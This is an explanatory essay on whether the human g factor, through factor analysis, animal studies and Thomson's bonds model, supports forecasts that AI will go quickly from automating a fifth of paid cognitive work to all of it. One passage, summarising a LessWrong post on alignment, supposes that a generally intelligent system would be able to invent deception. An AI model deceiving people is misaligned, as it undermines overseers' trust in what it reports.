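# The human g factor as an analogy for machine general intelligence

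## What the g factor is and what it is used to argue about AI

The g factor is a statistical summary of a pattern in mental test scores. People who do well on one kind of test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as mentally rotating shapes or repeating back strings of digits, and a single number per person captures a good part of this tendency. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what, if anything, in the mind or brain causes it. More recently, some AI forecasters have borrowed the idea. They reason that if human ability has a large general component, machine ability may have one as well, and that a machine with enough of it could do most kinds of mental work.

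The g factor is used to argue about how soon AI systems could do all the cognitive work that people do for pay, once they can do a fifth of it.

### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Tom Davidson turned that question into a quantity in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. His unit is effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Engineers measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable system with a tenth of the FLOP, each FLOP counts as ten did with the old algorithms. The *effective FLOP gap* is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI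 that can perform all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can perform 20% of them.

The percentages are weighted by pay. In the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson weights each task by the share of all earnings that people received for doing it in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, so it includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak as well as an accountant's whole day. AI must also be able to perform the task "readily", meaning that organisations would profit from changing their workflows to suit it and could do so within a year. A collection of specialised systems can meet the definition together, and Davidson thinks his framework fits that case better than a single general system. He concedes that the 20% figure is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, and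 by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

Davidson uses a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which tasks are patches of ground in a landscape and AI capability is the level of the sea. A patch's area is the task's economic value. Its height is the task's difficulty, meaning the level of ability, or of effective compute, at which an AI system first performs it well enough. The effective FLOP gap is how far the sea must rise between covering a fifth of the land and covering all of it. If the last four-fifths is a low plateau, it floods almost at once, but a few high peaks can stay dry for a very long time.

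Davidson's best guess in 2023 was 4 orders of magnitude. (An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so this means 10,000 times as much effective compute.) He thought anything from about 1 to about 8 OOMs plausible, which is a range from ten times to a hundred million times. The clues he had to go on pointed in different directions:

- OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took roughly 300 times the effective compute of its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size would separate 20% from 100%, which comes to about 5 OOMs.
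- In an extrapolation of language-model scores on benchmarks (the standard sets of problems on which developers test AI), the first benchmark was solved about 4 OOMs ahead of the last. He expected real work to vary more than benchmarks do.
- If some work requires a model to think for a month on each training example, where other work requires ten seconds, that difference alone is worth about 5 OOMs.
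- The relation between brain size and IQ in people suggested a much smaller gap, of about 2 OOMs, and so did the practical trouble of automating only part of a job.

He called all of this weak evidence, and he made his guess when, by his own estimate, AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive work.

The width of the gap matters because it sets the time available. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the same framework, gives some examples. If the gap is about 3.5 OOMs and effective compute grows by 1.3 OOMs a year, crossing it takes about three years. A gap of 1 OOM at 2 OOMs a year takes six months, and a gap of 8 OOMs at half an OOM a year takes sixteen years. A good argument for the low end of Davidson's range would therefore also be an argument that the world will get months of warning rather than years. One such argument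 would be that cognitive abilities are linked, so that whatever lets a system do some cognitive tasks lets it do most of them. At first sight, human test scores look like evidence for this.

### Correlation and the positive manifold

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. A standard deviation is the typical distance of a score from the average. If a vocabulary test and a digit-memory test correlate at 0.5, people who score one standard deviation above average on vocabulary will score, on average, half a standard deviation above average on memory. At a correlation of 0 their average memory score would be the same as everyone else's, and at 1 they would score as far above average on memory as on vocabulary. At 0.5, many individuals go against the trend. The square of the correlation is the share of the differences in one score that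 the other accounts for, which here is a quarter.

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on quite different mental tests all correlated positively, and he proposed a single underlying variable, "general intelligence" or g, to explain this. Psychologists now call the pattern the *positive manifold*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that it has held up across test batteries, populations and cultures. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) reports an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 and adds that people outside the field tend not to appreciate how strong this is. Since time spent on one skill is taken from others, strong verbal reasoners might instead have turned out to be weak spatial reasoners.

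An IQ test makes practical use of this pattern. The examiner gives a person a battery of subtests, such as word meanings, number problems, visual puzzles and memory span, then adds up the results and rescales the total so that the population average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. An IQ of 115 places someone above about 84% of the population. Adding such different scores together makes sense largely because they correlate. A person's particular strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out in the total, while whatever the subtests have in common adds up, so an IQ score is a reasonable estimate of g.

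### How a general factor comes out of the scores

Factor analysis is a family of methods for describing many correlated scores with a few numbers. Its simplest relative, principal component analysis, is easy to work through by hand.

In a simple example, four tests are scaled so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at 0.5. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, the usual measure of how much people differ. The total variance of the four tests is 4. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the four scores that has the largest variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always increase the variance. Since every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, equal weights give the largest variance, so each weight is one half.

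The plain total of the four scores has a variance of 10, made up of 1 for each of the four tests and 0.5 for each of the 12 ordered pairs of different tests. Halving every score divides the variance by four, so this weighted sum has a variance of 2.5. The weighted sum is the first principal component, and its variance is called its eigenvalue. It accounts for 2.5 of the tests' combined variance of 4, or 62.5%. Three other components, each with a variance of 0.5, account for the rest.

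The same reasoning works for any number of tests k that all correlate at r:

size of the first component = 1 + (k − 1)r

Dividing the component's size by k gives the variance explained, the share of all differences in scores that the component accounts for. With four uncorrelated tests, the first component has size 1 and explains 25%, no more than any single test. With ten tests at r = 0.5 it explains 55%, and the share approaches r as the number of tests grows. Correlations in real batteries differ from pair to pair, so the formula is only an approximation, but it shows how average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 lead to a general component that explains roughly half the differences in people's scores.

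Factor analysis in the strict sense sets aside the variance peculiar to each test, including measurement error, before estimating what the tests share. On the four imaginary tests, it would attribute 50% of the total variance to the general factor, compared with 62.5% under principal component analysis. This difference in method probably helps explain why published figures for people differ somewhat. Gignac and Szodorai put the general factor at 35 to 50% of the total variance in test performance, and Krakauer gives 40 to 60% for the first principal component. By either estimate, g leaves about half of the differences between people on mental tests unexplained.

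Much of that other half has structure of its own. In 1993 the American psychologist John B. Carroll published a survey of factor-analytic studies that arranged mental abilities in three layers. Its descendant, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, is probably the most widely recognised model of intelligence today. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities such as induction, reading comprehension and spatial relations. These cluster into broad abilities, 17 of them in the version that Gignac and Szodorai describe, including fluid reasoning (skill with unfamiliar problems) and comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned and understood). Broad abilities correlate with each other at about 0.60 to 0.65, more strongly than single tests do, and g is the layer above them. Some theorists, including Horn, one of the model's namesakes, have preferred to leave out g and stop at the correlated broad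 abilities.

### What "general" can mean

*Psychometric g* is the statistical factor that the calculation above produces. It is a stable description of scores. Krakauer reports that g factors from independently constructed batteries correlate at more than 0.95.

*Causal g* is the further claim that one real capacity in the mind or brain produces the correlations. Spearman thought of this capacity as a kind of mental energy, and later proposals include how fast or efficiently the brain processes information. Krakauer calls it "psychological g" and treats it as a theoretical possibility. The worked example, which used only six correlations of 0.5, shows why causal g needs its own name. If all the tests in a battery correlate positively, every test will contribute positively to the first component, whatever produced the correlations. Several psychologists have proposed ways the correlations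 could arise without a single underlying capacity.

The g factor is a statistic, but the usual diagram of Carroll's hierarchy presents it as a cause, with causal arrows running from g down to the broad abilities. Gignac and Szodorai point out that some researchers who work with g do not regard it as a cognitive process. Arthur Jensen, one of its best-known defenders, thought that some general property of the nervous system must lie behind the correlations, but he called it a misunderstanding to think of g as a psychological process. He described g as a "distillate" of what differences on all mental tests have in common.

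In discussions of AI, *general intelligence* usually means breadth, the ability to learn or carry out many kinds of task, rather than g. Gignac and Szodorai sort the common definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into those that require human-level performance and those that require a system to perceive, learn and act across many settings. They argue that neither kind has much to do with g as psychologists understand it. Researchers have found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans. Some dogs score higher on g than others, but even the highest scorers can learn far fewer kinds of task than people can. Breadth is also possible without g. If a thousand identical copies of a machine could do every job in the economy, they would show no g, because there would be no differences in their scores to correlate.

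Some definitions of AGI combine ideas from psychometrics with a criterion of breadth. According to Krakauer, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 to define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model to list the relevant abilities. That model comes from the study of human test scores, but the definition only requires a level of performance across the whole list, so a system could meet it even if its abilities shared no common factor.

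### The analogy, step by step

Scott Alexander, writing about Davidson's framework on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes it as ranking all present and future AIs on a one-dimensional scale of effective compute, on the assumption that more effective compute means more intelligence. He then uses human intelligence to give an argument that the compute gap between an AI that can do 20% of jobs and one that can do all of them is narrow. Perhaps people of low intelligence can do 20% of jobs, so an AI as intelligent as they are could too. Judging by brain size, less than a factor of ten in compute separates these people from very intelligent ones, so not much more should separate the two AIs. Alexander doubted this argument himself, because AI systems could already write coherent essays with good spelling, which the people in his example could not. Perhaps, then, machines and people cannot be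 ranked on one scale in this way.

Spelled out, the analogy with g runs as follows.

1. Across people, scores on all kinds of mental tests correlate positively.
2. One real capacity, causal g, produces those correlations.
3. Machines can have a capacity of the same sort, and developers can give them more of it.
4. Past some level, this capacity brings most cognitive tasks within a system's reach.
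5. So little extra effective compute separates AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work from AI that can do all of it, and the effective FLOP gap is narrow.

The word "general" changes meaning between steps. In step 1 it describes a table of correlations, in step 2 it describes a cause, and by step 4 it means the range of things that one system can do. Each change needs its own evidence, but a writer who says "general intelligence" throughout can easily make all of them without noticing. Psychologists broadly accept step 1 but have never agreed about step 2.

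In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work stressed a difference between brains and AI systems that matters when the idea is extended to machines (step 3). The reviewer would expect a scaled-up primate brain to overtake humans in nearly everything at about the same time, because other primates have a cognitive architecture very similar to the human one. AI has a different architecture and will likely become useful in many domains before it surpasses people in all of them. The reviewer did not think this argument conclusive, because a system far enough ahead in some domains might make up for its weaknesses in others, much as human ingenuity makes up for running more slowly than a cheetah.

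The same reviewer suggested thinking about which tasks come within reach (step 4) by placing every task on a chart with two axes. The horizontal axis is the lowest IQ at which a person can do the task competitively, and the vertical axis is how hard the task is for machines compared with people. Human intelligence varies only along the horizontal axis, but automation has to move from the bottom left corner to the top right, which should take longer than moving straight from left to right. On this view, the compute equivalent of the human IQ range is a lower bound on the effective FLOP gap, possibly an extremely loose one.

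One can also argue for a narrow gap (step 5) without any causal g. Davidson's report raises the possibility that AI will become able to automate most large tasks at about the same time because they need similar capabilities or have similar subtasks, and illustrates this with a toy model. The model has 100 small tasks, which AI masters one by one in random order. Every large task needs 90 of them, and practical difficulties prevent even partial automation of a large task until AI can do 80 of its 90 parts. Partial automation of a typical large task therefore becomes possible when AI has mastered about 89 of the 100 small tasks, and full automation when it has mastered practically all of them. A typical large task thus goes from no automation to full automation while AI masters roughly the last 11 small tasks.

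In this model, AI masters the large tasks at nearly the same point because they share small tasks, not because of any general capacity. But the model measures progress by the number of small tasks mastered, while the effective FLOP gap measures it in compute. If the last eleven small tasks are also the hardest for AI, mastering them could take thousands of times the effective compute needed for the first 89. The gap would then be wide even though AI mastered all the large tasks at nearly the same point in the count of small tasks.

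## The view that g shows one general capacity that machines could also acquire

An argument from human test scores to machines needs causal g (step 2 of the analogy) or a substitute for it. Psychologists have collected evidence for causal g for more than a century, and some of it is good. Writers on AI rely on this evidence less than one might expect. Scott Alexander needs only the correlations between test scores, a reply to one of his critics replaces g with raw computation, and the boldest claim about general intelligence in machines doesn't use test scores.

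### Spearman's single cause

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, proposed that every test draws on both g and a skill specific to that test. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he had trouble defining what g measured or how it worked, but he always regarded it as more than a statistic.

The theory also predicts how the correlations between tests relate to one another. A test's correlation with g is called its *loading*. If two tests have only g in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7, puzzles 0.6 and digit memory 0.5. Vocabulary and arithmetic should then correlate at 0.56 and puzzles and memory at 0.30, and the product of those two correlations is 0.168. Pairing vocabulary with puzzles (0.48) and arithmetic with memory (0.35) also gives a product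 of 0.168, because the same four loadings are multiplied. If g is the only common cause, this equality has to hold for any four tests.

Real test batteries only roughly fit the pattern that a single common factor would produce. Two vocabulary tests correlate more strongly than their g loadings imply because both depend on vocabulary knowledge as well as g. Carroll's model accounts for this kind of extra correlation with broad abilities. Today's defenders of causal g therefore make a weaker claim than Spearman did. They think one cause affects all the tests and other causes affect only some of them.

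### The same g from different tests

Horn objected to g and left it out of his own model of abilities. As Johnson and Bouchard (2005) explain, he and Cattell believed that different batteries of tests would yield different general factors. If so, a general factor would reflect the choices of whoever built the battery, and there would be no point in looking for it in the brain.

Two g factors can agree for uninteresting reasons. In 1991, two researchers extracted g from the same scores by several methods, and the results correlated at 0.930 to 0.999. They noted that a theorem from 1938 more or less guarantees this, because if all the tests correlate positively, any two weighted totals with only positive weights will be nearly the same.

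*Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) compared the g factors from three test batteries. The 436 participants, aged 18 to 79, came from a study of twins who grew up apart, which also included some of the twins' spouses and relatives. They took 42 tests in total. Different teams had built the batteries on different ideas of what intelligence consists of, and no task appeared in more than one battery. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, and another emphasised nonverbal reasoning and patterns. The third, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, was more balanced and mostly asked for free answers instead of multiple choice. The researchers estimated a separate g for each battery, above that battery's own broad abilities. The estimated correlations between the three g factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

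These figures depend on how tests from different batteries correlate. If two such tests each have a loading of 0.7 on the g of their own battery, and the two g factors are identical, the tests should correlate at 0.49. If the g factors correlate at only 0.8, the tests should correlate at about 0.39. The scores matched the first case, except for some similar tests that the researchers allowed to correlate more than g alone would predict. A model with one g for all three batteries fitted practically as well as a model with three. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reports a replication with five batteries.

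So Horn's prediction failed, at least for broad batteries. The result is weaker evidence about what g is. Johnson and colleagues note that it gives no information about the factor's biological basis. They also warn against treating the differences that g leaves unexplained as noise, since the same more specific abilities appeared repeatedly across batteries. A single capacity is only one possible explanation for the agreement among the three g factors. They would also agree if every broad battery happened to draw on much the same mixture of mental processes.

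Among the broad abilities, fluid reasoning is closest to g, but among single tests, the closest are usually tests of what people have learned. Kaufman (2012) found both patterns in two large American batteries, and *More than just 1 g* treats the mismatch as a paradox that needs a solution. The mismatch also appears in the data of Johnson and colleagues, where the three vocabulary tests had g loadings of 0.81 or 0.82, while Raven's matrices, a set of visual pattern puzzles that many people consider the best single measure of g, had a loading of 0.67 (the participants took a slightly modified version). If g were simply a reasoning ability, one would expect the reasoning puzzles to have a higher loading.

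Other evidence for causal g comes from biology. Reaction-time tasks require almost no knowledge, yet speed on them correlates with g. Johnson and colleagues cite work from 1989 that found this relationship consistent across several intelligence tests. Behaviour geneticists report that what different abilities share is mostly genetic in origin, while what is specific to each is mostly environmental. Both findings fit well with Jensen's idea that some general property of the nervous system lies behind the correlations among abilities, but also with the idea that many genes each have a small effect on many different processes. Step 2 of the analogy therefore has serious evidence behind it but is still open.

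### Jobs and schooling

In *Why g matters* (1997), the American psychologist Linda Gottfredson argued that g is essentially the ability to deal with complexity, and that it therefore predicts performance better in more complex jobs. This version of g probably carries over most naturally to AI, because it describes a capacity that is useful across the whole economy.

The main dispute is about how strongly general mental ability predicts job performance. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 review, for a long time the standard reference, put the correlation at 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues put it at 0.31. Squaring these correlations gives the share of differences in job performance that ability accounts for, which is about 26% on the older estimate and 10% on the newer one. The estimates differ because of how much they correct for the effect of hiring. Employers tend to hire people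 with higher scores, so the employees whose work they can rate have more similar scores than the applicants did, which makes the correlation look smaller than it is. Researchers adjust it upwards to compensate. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had adjusted far too much, because most of the studies had tested existing employees, and in such studies the distortion is usually small.

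The link is closer for schooling. Kaufman compared g from ability tests with a second general factor extracted from tests of reading, writing and mathematics, in samples of 2,520 and 4,969 American children and teenagers. The two factors correlated at about 0.83 on average. That is high, but unlike the three g factors in Johnson's study, these two are not practically identical. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) adds that specific abilities improve long-term forecasts of how people's lives turn out, beyond what g predicts.

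### Mice and other species

Shared schooling, language or test-taking habits might make people's scores correlate, but laboratory mice have none of these. In *Individual Differences in the Expression of a "General" Learning Ability in Mice*, Matzel, Han and colleagues (2003) gave 56 mice five learning tasks, which required them to learn that a signal predicted something unpleasant, avoid a place where something unpleasant had happened, find their way by keeping track of their own movements, tell smells apart, and navigate a space. The group explains in *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* that each task made different sensory and motor demands, and that they chose a genetically varied strain so that there would be differences to measure. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the differences between them.

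With five unrelated tasks, the first component would still account for 20% of the variance. A share of 38% implies an average correlation between tasks of roughly 0.22, about half of what people show. *Domain-Specific and Domain-General Learning Factors are Expressed in Genetically Heterogeneous CD-1 mice* (Kolata, Light and Matzel, 2008) puts the range across the group's experiments at 30 to 44% and also reports narrower factors, like those psychologists find in people. Results from other laboratories are less uniform. In 2002 Galsworthy and colleagues found a general factor of about 30%. In 2003 Locurto and colleagues ran a similar battery with some added control measures. The tasks did not all correlate positively, so they described the differences with three factors.

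The mouse studies make it hard to believe that schooling alone produces the positive manifold, but they are much weaker evidence that a capacity for learning does, because a healthier or calmer mouse might also do better on every task.

Some researchers write a capital *G* for a general factor across species and keep g for one within a species. In 2011 Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compiled reports of five kinds of behaviour, including tool use, social learning and deception, in 62 primate species. Species that scored high on one kind tended to score high on the others. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed studies within and across species. They thought the results were consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but wanted further tests of whether the statistical factor should be called general intelligence.

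G is arguably a better guide than g for the analogy with AI. Human brains share the same overall plan and differ modestly in size, so g describes the effects of small variations within one design. AI systems differ enormously in size, as well as in design and training, which makes them more like different species than different people. If bigger brains brought broad gains across species despite differences in design, it would be more reasonable to expect the same of bigger AI models, which is most of what step 3 requires.

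However, the evidence for G is weaker than the evidence for g. A monkey and a fish cannot take the same test, and even among primates the researchers had to rely on published reports of what animals had done. Related species also inherit traits from common ancestors, so 62 species count as fewer than 62 independent observations. And a sample of primates does not vary much in design, which was the point Davidson's reviewer made about scaling up a primate brain.

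Several of the commentaries published with the review by Burkart and colleagues rejected the inference from a general factor to a general capacity. *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that this inference confuses a pattern in the scores with a feature of the mind, since general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (Arden and Zietsch, 2017) objected to ranking species by cognitive ability and to the way the review used g and G. *Of mice and men, nature and nurture, and a few red herrings* (Hauser, 2017) argued that the review set up a false choice between a mind made of inflexible, specialised modules and a mind with one general ability. If Hauser is right, evidence against a purely modular animal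 mind is only weak evidence for general intelligence, because people who doubt general intelligence need not believe in purely modular minds.

### Intelligence as a bundle of correlations

Alexander's argument avoids most of this trouble because it makes a weaker claim. In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he answers the charge that people who worry about runaway AI must believe in some mystical essence of intelligence by arguing that intelligence exists in the same way that strength does. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for many statements about weights, boxing, wrestling and grip, which are so closely correlated that they will probably all be true or all be false. The shorthand breaks down for Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might be the better boxer and the other might lift more, but the word is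 still useful. Alexander would agree that people should give up the word if arm strength turned out to be unrelated to grip strength or to winning fights.

Alexander thinks that intelligence passes the same test about as well. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, correlate at 0.72, while grip strength in a person's two hands correlates at 0.76. He also mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. Alexander thinks people are right to be struck by how low that is for the best chess player on earth, and also right to be struck that a man selected purely for chess landed in the top 1% for IQ.

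He attributes these correlations to several causes rather than one. Some are mundane, such as education, nutrition, lead exposure, test-taking skill and age, each of which affects many abilities at once. Others are more fundamental, such as brain size and the insulation of nerve fibres. He explains differences between species mainly by the number of neurons and partly by the length of childhood, except for specialised instincts such as navigation in birds. His argument works with any mixture of these causes. He takes step 1 from psychology and does not need step 2.

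Alexander's evidence for step 3 comes from the history of AI. He says that in the 2000s and 2010s it was fashionable to dismiss "intelligence" as a mirage and to insist on embodiment, emotion, or patient work by linguists and vision scientists. Then OpenAI trained large neural networks on large amounts of data, and this worked better. The computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the general pattern the Bitter Lesson, meaning that more computation and training data keep working better than clever attempts to build understanding into a system by hand. Alexander describes both brains and AI models as blobs of neural network, and argues that a bigger blob with a cleverer arrangement and more training data will probably do better on a very wide range of cognitive tasks. He says this is why chimps are smarter than cows and GPT-4 is smarter than GPT-2.

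He expects a very large and well-trained blob to be smarter than people in many ways, but perhaps not in every way, since people do not beat chimps at everything. He claims only that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI designs better AI, is a coherent idea, and refers readers to his essay on Davidson for reasons to think it might happen. His essay therefore includes step 4 only as a loose expectation about "a lot of different ways" and omits step 5.

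The essay also compares things that are very far apart: Einstein and a toddler, a chimp and a cow, GPT-2 and GPT-4. One member of each pair is better at nearly everything, so the word "smarter" is unlikely to mislead. The effective FLOP gap involves a finer comparison. For much of the way across it, AI might be well ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others, so the comparison would be more like Tyson and Schwarzenegger than Tyson and the grandmother. Alexander himself considers the shorthand unreliable in such cases.

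### Raw computation in the place of g

*Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likens IQ to an imaginary "football quotient" and argues that AI systems, unlike people, differ too much in architecture to share a g factor. A commenter agreed but called the raw amount of computation "a huge caveat".

The commenter argues that all the regions of one person's brain use basically the same design of neuron, which varies a little between people. Someone whose neurons work slightly better would have a slight advantage in everything from vocabulary to reaction time, and the commenter notes that g does correlate with reaction speed and even with accuracy in shooting. The strength of g would be much more surprising if each region had its own kind of neuron. Chips and software play a similar part in AI, where more computation or a more efficient version of PyTorch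 (a software library many developers use to build models) helps with whatever a model is learning to do. The commenter thought that increases in data and computation had driven most of the progress in AI over the previous twenty years.

The two sides drew different conclusions from Voyager, a system that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager mined diamonds but could not build a house, because it had hardly any vision. For the critic, this showed that AI consists of separate functions that must be added one by one. The commenter was impressed that a program trained to predict text had got so far without seeing, and thought that the critic's view had made sense five years earlier but was making less sense as general models grew. The commenter expected that models which also handled images would need little extra effort to write the code for football-playing robots.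 Both sides had a point about the models of 2023. Extra computation does not enable a model to process images if it has no image input, but once developers have added one, a larger model will usually make better use of it.

Computation has one clear advantage over g as the source of broad ability, because developers choose how much of it to use, whereas nobody can raise causal g in a person by a known amount and observe the effect. For machines, the proposal therefore replaces the inference in step 2 with something people can observe and control, and step 3 becomes nearly trivial. Computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency is Davidson's effective compute, so the proposal amounts to saying that the sea in his landscape is real and rises everywhere at once. It does not specify how high the land is, so steps 4 and 5 remain assumptions.

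One could try to support step 4 with a fact about engineering. The title of *The local unit of intelligence is FLOPs*, another LessWrong post, expresses much the same idea about computation. In the post's discussion, one contributor expected developers to build general models and fit small, cheap adapters to them for each application, like apps on an operating system. If AI reaches the workplace this way, an improvement in the general model could make many applications possible at about the same time. Another participant pointed out that developers currently have to retrain those adapters for each new version of a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has considered a "deep" reading of benchmark scores in which one underlying ability raises them all. This reading would support step 4 more directly.

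### General intelligence as a yes-or-no property

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 LessWrong post, makes the much stronger claim that general intelligence is binary. On this view, a system either has it or lacks it, and a system that has it works differently from any that lacks it. This claim is central to the post's view of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The post associates that view with the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, with the caveat that they may disagree with how it is presented.

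Two analogies are meant to make this less strange. The first is Turing-completeness. A set of rules for handling data is *Turing-complete* if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A system that falls just short of this can never perform some computations, so at least one important capability is all-or-nothing. The second is probability theory, which is the only system that meets a few simple requirements for reasoning from limited information. So at least one kind of good thinking can take only one form.

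The post then argues that human thought is universal in a similar sense. People can represent any mathematical object and bundle many small things into one larger thing with rules of its own, as when a series of chess moves becomes a strategy. Some systems are too complicated to hold in mind, but pen and paper help, and the post treats this as only a limit of quantity. Any agent in a world larger than its own mind would need the same ability, because it cannot know what it will have to understand next. On this view, general intelligence is whatever lets a mind work out good methods for an unfamiliar situation without long trial and error.

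The author thought the language models of early 2023 lacked this capacity. A model told that a nonsense string of letters stands for −1 can add 3 to it and answer 2. The author's explanation is that the model has a ready-made module with a slot for the variable's name, and that everything else it does works the same way, with vast numbers of modules stacked up to very abstract levels. In this account, the model can fill in the slots but cannot build new modules while it is running. Part of the evidence was that the models had produced no scientific breakthroughs, which is an argument about the models of that time and not about those of 2026.

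Psychometric g has almost no role in this theory. The post mentions it once, as an example of how minds that all have general intelligence can still differ, because the general component in each may have more or less computing power behind it. The author says in the comments that practically every human has general intelligence. The theory would be unaffected if the positive manifold disappeared from human test scores. Nor can the positive manifold support the theory, because everyone who takes an IQ test has general intelligence, and comparing people who all have it cannot show what having it does. The yes-or-no view therefore skips steps 1 and 2. It gets step 3 from the claim that general intelligence is an algorithm, which a machine could run as well as a brain. It gets step 4 from the claim that this algorithm cannot be confined to one domain, so a system that could invent a new field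 of mathematics would also have what it needs to invent deception.

The first reply under the post questioned the comparison with Turing-completeness, which is an extremely low threshold. Some computers with a single instruction are Turing-complete, and so is Rule 110, a simple rule for colouring a row of cells black or white. Once a system is past the threshold, all further improvement comes from more memory and better programs. The commenter suggested that thinking may be similar, and that neural networks may have crossed the threshold around 1995. The commenter also observed that logic, planning, strategy games, language and art had each seemed to require a core of generality until engineers found ways to do them piece by piece.

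In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, the author answered that if general intelligence were both simple and useful without large amounts of complex data, researchers would have written it by hand last century. The author also asked why people seem able to understand any animal's behaviour, since without true generality one might expect an octopus to succeed by methods no human could understand. The commenter was not persuaded, replying that researchers have long had fully general planning methods on paper and that these have contributed little to what AI can do. One example is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable model of its surroundings. The commenter added that the gap between people and other animals could come from language and culture, which let people accumulate knowledge over generations, and that this process need not be all-or-nothing.

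Another commenter granted that universality might be binary but denied that this would matter much. The underlying qualities, such as how general a system's learned methods are, could grow smoothly and cross a threshold on the way. On this account, current models may already have crossed it without anyone noticing a jump. This seems to me the most damaging reply, because it keeps the post's definitions and rejects only the discontinuity.

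The two commenters' alternatives are hard to test against the post's theory. The author considered training a model on everything people knew up to some date and checking whether it could make later discoveries. A small discovery might only require combining ideas already in the data, while a large one is beyond most humans, so a weak general intelligence would also fail the test. A discovery of intermediate difficulty might settle the matter, but the author did not know how to find one. The second commenter still thought that some test should be possible, and suggested removing everything about one scientific field from the training data and seeing whether the model could reinvent the field when given the problems that had motivated it. The author agreed that this would be useful. Without such a test, the theory is compatible with almost any record of gradual progress.

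Even if the theory is right, it does not quite establish step 5. The author suspects that developers already use far more computation than general intelligence needs, so the end of the process could be very fast, with the first system to acquire general intelligence going from weak to superhuman within a few steps of a single training run. But the effective FLOP gap begins when AI can do a fifth of cognitive work, and a large enough collection of ready-made modules might manage that without general intelligence. The author did not expect scaling up language models to ever produce the missing algorithm for general intelligence. In that case, the gap would include all the growth in effective compute before somebody found the algorithm, which could be one order of magnitude or eight.

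## The view that test scores correlate without any single capacity

By 1914 another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, had realised that test scores could correlate without the single cause Spearman had inferred. Psychologists have since proposed two more explanations of the correlations that do not treat g as a cause. All three are compatible with g as a description of the scores, but they differ on why the scores correlate. This matters for machines because each mechanism has different implications for whether progress on one task brings progress on others.

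### Thomson's overlapping elements

Thomson supposed that the mind has a very large number of small elements, which he called bonds, and that every mental test draws on some of them. The bonds are independent, so a person who is strong in one is no more likely than anyone else to be strong in another. Scores on two tests correlate because the tests draw on some of the same bonds.

Suppose there are 1,000 independent elements, each test uses a random half of them, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths on those 500 elements. Any two tests then share about 250 elements. If each element has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 500, of which about 250 comes from the shared elements. The correlation is 250 divided by 500, or 0.5, which is about what psychologists find between real tests. A battery of ten such tests would have a strong general factor, yet all ten would use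 only about one of the 1,000 elements in common.

The same reasoning works for tests that use different amounts. If one test uses a share p of the elements and another uses a share q, then on average

correlation = √p × √q

This is Spearman's product rule, with √p and √q in place of the loadings. The four imaginary tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 could just as well be tests that use 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of the elements. Vocabulary and arithmetic would share about 314 elements and correlate at 0.56, as they did before. So the equality that Spearman's theory requires of any four tests also holds, apart from small chance deviations, when there is no g.

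Thomson's model attracted little support for decades. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived it and, comparing it with the general-factor model, concluded that "there is no statistical means of distinguishing between the two". A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), explains how to fit the bonds model to test scores. It treats the two models as statistically indistinguishable but as radically different interpretations of how the brain works.

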